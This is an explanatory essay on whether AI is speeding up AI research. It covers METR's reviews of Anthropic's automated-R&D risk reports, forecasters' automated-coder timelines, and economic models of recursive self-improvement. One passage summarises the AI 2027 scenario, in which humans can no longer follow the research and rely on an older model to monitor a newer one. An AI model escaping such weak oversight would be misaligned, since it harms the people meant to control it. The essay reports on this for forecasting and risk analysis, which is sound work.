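METR has reviewed Anthropic's argument about automated research twice. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR agreed, but mainly because of evidence that came out after Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own tests. It found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse to show much about risk, and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

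METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. Agents that fail half the time can't run a laboratory, but the calculations for full checking show that they can still help one move faster, so a company that watches only for full automation could miss the speedup.

Anthropic said in its August report that its models had not reached the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. Models can cross it while the risk is still low, because it is meant to give warning before models become dangerous.

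Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the evaluators' report and Anthropic's policy and said the company seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", thezvi reports. Anthropic has not accepted this, but its co-founder Sam McCandlish has promised an analysis that will include where the company stands against its policy, according to ETV Bharat.

The public evidence can't settle the matter. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence that Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. The evidence probably supports no word stronger than "plausible". METR's estimate of Anthropic's overall speed-up is also close to the threshold of a factor of two, so small changes in the method would determine which side the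 company falls on.

### What forecasters require

The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sets its automated coder milestone at the point where a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is a much stronger version of the question in OpenAI's survey, in which the median research employee valued frontier agents at 40% of the team's headcount.

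The definition of an automated coder requires an agent that can handle nearly all the engineering, because no engineers would be left to do the tasks the agent couldn't. It doesn't require unsupervised delegation, since the company's researchers could still check the code.

The project's original model used METR's coding horizons to estimate how far AI still had to go to reach this milestone. The estimate depends heavily on the horizon required. If an automated coder needs 80% success on jobs that take a person a working year, or 2,000 hours, Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of about three hours would have to double about nine times. That would take a little over three years at one doubling every four months. If a working month of 170 hours were enough, it would take just under two years. In either case, the agent would still fail one in five jobs of the required length.

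The group's forecast dates have moved a long way in both directions. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, partly because it assumed AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. In the first quarter of 2026, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median estimate for the arrival of an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

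After METR's November report, the group's forecasters all judged that a superhuman AI researcher, which could take over every part of AI research, would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. thezvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Eli Lifland's previous median was around 2030. Lifland also said that, if METR is right, the acceleration caused by AI is five months ahead of that in *AI 2027*.

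*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, assumes far more autonomy than anyone has measured. In its fictional scenario, a company runs 200,000 copies of a superhuman coder in March 2027, which makes its algorithmic progress about four times as fast. By September, the company has a model that does AI research better than any person. People can no longer follow most of the work, and they rely on an older model to monitor the newer one. They would then check almost none of the results themselves, so the outcome would depend on how well the agents corrected their own errors and how well the monitoring worked.

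The scenario could be right about how much research speeds up but wrong about how much agents can do on their own. METR found that Anthropic's research had sped up mainly because people used AI as an assistant. Research moving faster than in the scenario is therefore weak evidence that agents can do the later steps without people.

### Whether agents need good judgement first

Some researchers think that agents will have to become reliable at open-ended research before AI can drive its own progress. Kirgis and colleagues point out that many forecasts of very fast progress depend on handing entire projects to agents, and their agents failed to complete such projects well. The AI Futures Project's forecasters think agents are limited mainly by their "research taste", the ability to choose promising ideas and experiments, but expect this limit to disappear soon.

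Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that helps someone pick apples. The robot works on its own, but so far it has picked only the low-hanging fruit. If it picks 60 of the 100 apples on a tree, and those would have taken a person a fifth of the day, it makes the day only 1.25 times as productive. Counting agents' contributions can therefore exaggerate how much they help.

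METR's work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, suggests that improvements become hard to find even when progress can be measured perfectly. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast. METR used interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates to calculate that people needed about 16 hours of work for each further 1% speedup, or around $2,500 at $150 an hour. They spent most of that time on ideas that failed.

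METR then gave six AI models a highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each. At the human rate, $10,000 would buy a gain of about 4%. The agents made only small contributions. METR considers the human cost very uncertain, but the test shows that a trusted verifier isn't enough when good ideas are scarce and each attempt costs money. Prime Intellect's larger search on a version of the same problem beat its human baseline, so more attempts may help.

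Others doubt that agents need human judgement to make progress. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that within a year or two, each leading laboratory's workforce will grow from a few thousand people to hundreds of thousands of workers, nearly all of them AI. With that many workers, a laboratory could make progress even if very few attempts succeeded, provided it could recognise the successes. Many goals in AI research, such as a lower training cost or a higher test score, are easy to measure.

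AI reviewers could extend this approach to work that is harder to measure. Suppose three reviewers each catch 80% of failures and reject 30% of good work, and their mistakes are independent. If a result must pass all three, about 3% of the accepted results are wrong, even though the agent succeeds only 46% of the time. The reviewers would accept only about one attempt in six, but the laboratory can make more attempts if they are cheap. By this argument, a group of unreliable agents and unreliable reviewers could be more dependable than most human researchers.

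The argument depends mostly on the reviewers making independent mistakes. If all three miss the same failures and reject the same good work, the share that is wrong stays at 25%. Reviewers built on the same model or trained on the same data probably share blind spots with each other and with the agent whose work they review. The shadow evaluations couldn't test whether an AI reviewer would pass good work, because both papers were bad.

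The optimists have the stronger case for research with a measurable goal and attempts that take few resources, where agents already beat some human baselines. For open-ended work, they need reviewers that can tell good research from bad, which nobody has demonstrated yet. The dispute is then about how much of frontier development is the first kind of work, and whether gains on small, measurable problems carry over to the large training runs that determine how good a model is.

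### Whether the feedback loop is strong enough

Even agents that needed no supervision might not cause an intelligence explosion. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) separate whether AI can do the research from whether each improvement speeds up the next. They call progress a "self-sustaining acceleration" if it keeps speeding up without growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs.

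Their basic model follows algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. Better algorithms affect the pace of further improvement in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they produce more capable models, which help with the search. Economists measure such effects as elasticities, where an elasticity of 0.5 means that a 1% rise in one quantity raises another by 0.5%. Progress accelerates by itself if

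a + b × d > 1

In the sum a + bd, a is the direct effect of existing algorithms on the pace of improvement, b is the effect of model capability on that pace, and d is the effect of algorithms on capability. With assumed values of 0.5 for a, 0.6 for b and 0.5 for d, the total is 0.8, and progress would slow down unless the company kept adding researchers or computing power. If b doubled to 1.2, the total would be 1.1 and progress would speed up by itself.

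Under the model, full automation isn't sufficient, because ideas may become harder to find faster than the agents improve. It isn't necessary either, since the condition requires only that the number of people stops growing. A fixed staff who checked their agents' work could meet it if better models made them productive enough.

Cunningham and colleagues then made a rough estimate from existing data, using the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure capability. They found that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% to meet the condition. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At 14 points a year, productivity would have to grow about sevenfold annually, but 9% per point gives only about 3.3-fold growth.

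They conclude that the acceleration isn't self-sustaining yet, but that the loop has been getting stronger and could soon pass the threshold. They estimate that it is short by less than a factor of two, whereas Naam calculated that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger.

The 9% could easily be too high, because it comes from people's reports of their own productivity. Todd notes that software engineers in a METR study greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. In a survey, Anthropic's researchers reported a fourfold gain from Mythos, while Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated the real gain at about 1.6-fold. If the 9% were overstated by the same proportion, the true figure would be about 3% per point.

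It could also be too low for the newest models, and the loop may run into limits that the basic model doesn't include. Cunningham and colleagues discuss shortages of data, training compute and compute for experiments, and of human labour if agents can't do the parts of research that require taste. The checking time in the speed-up formula is also a human-labour limit. If better agents do more work but people still have to check it all, each extra point of capability will add less than the one before.

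In a METR (2026) note, two of the paper's co-authors, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, say that the effect of more capable models on the rate of algorithmic progress is the most uncertain link. They find no overwhelming evidence for any of the possible limits and can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. METR's later assessment of Anthropic also supported this view.

Reactions to that assessment differ. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo expects an intelligence explosion in 2027 and quotes a sceptic who wrote that METR's report "is missing too much". Cotra, who is alarmed, agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues have listed figures that AI companies could publish without giving away their methods. These include how fast their algorithms are improving, how they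 divide research spending between people, data and computing power, and what share of their technical advances AI produced.
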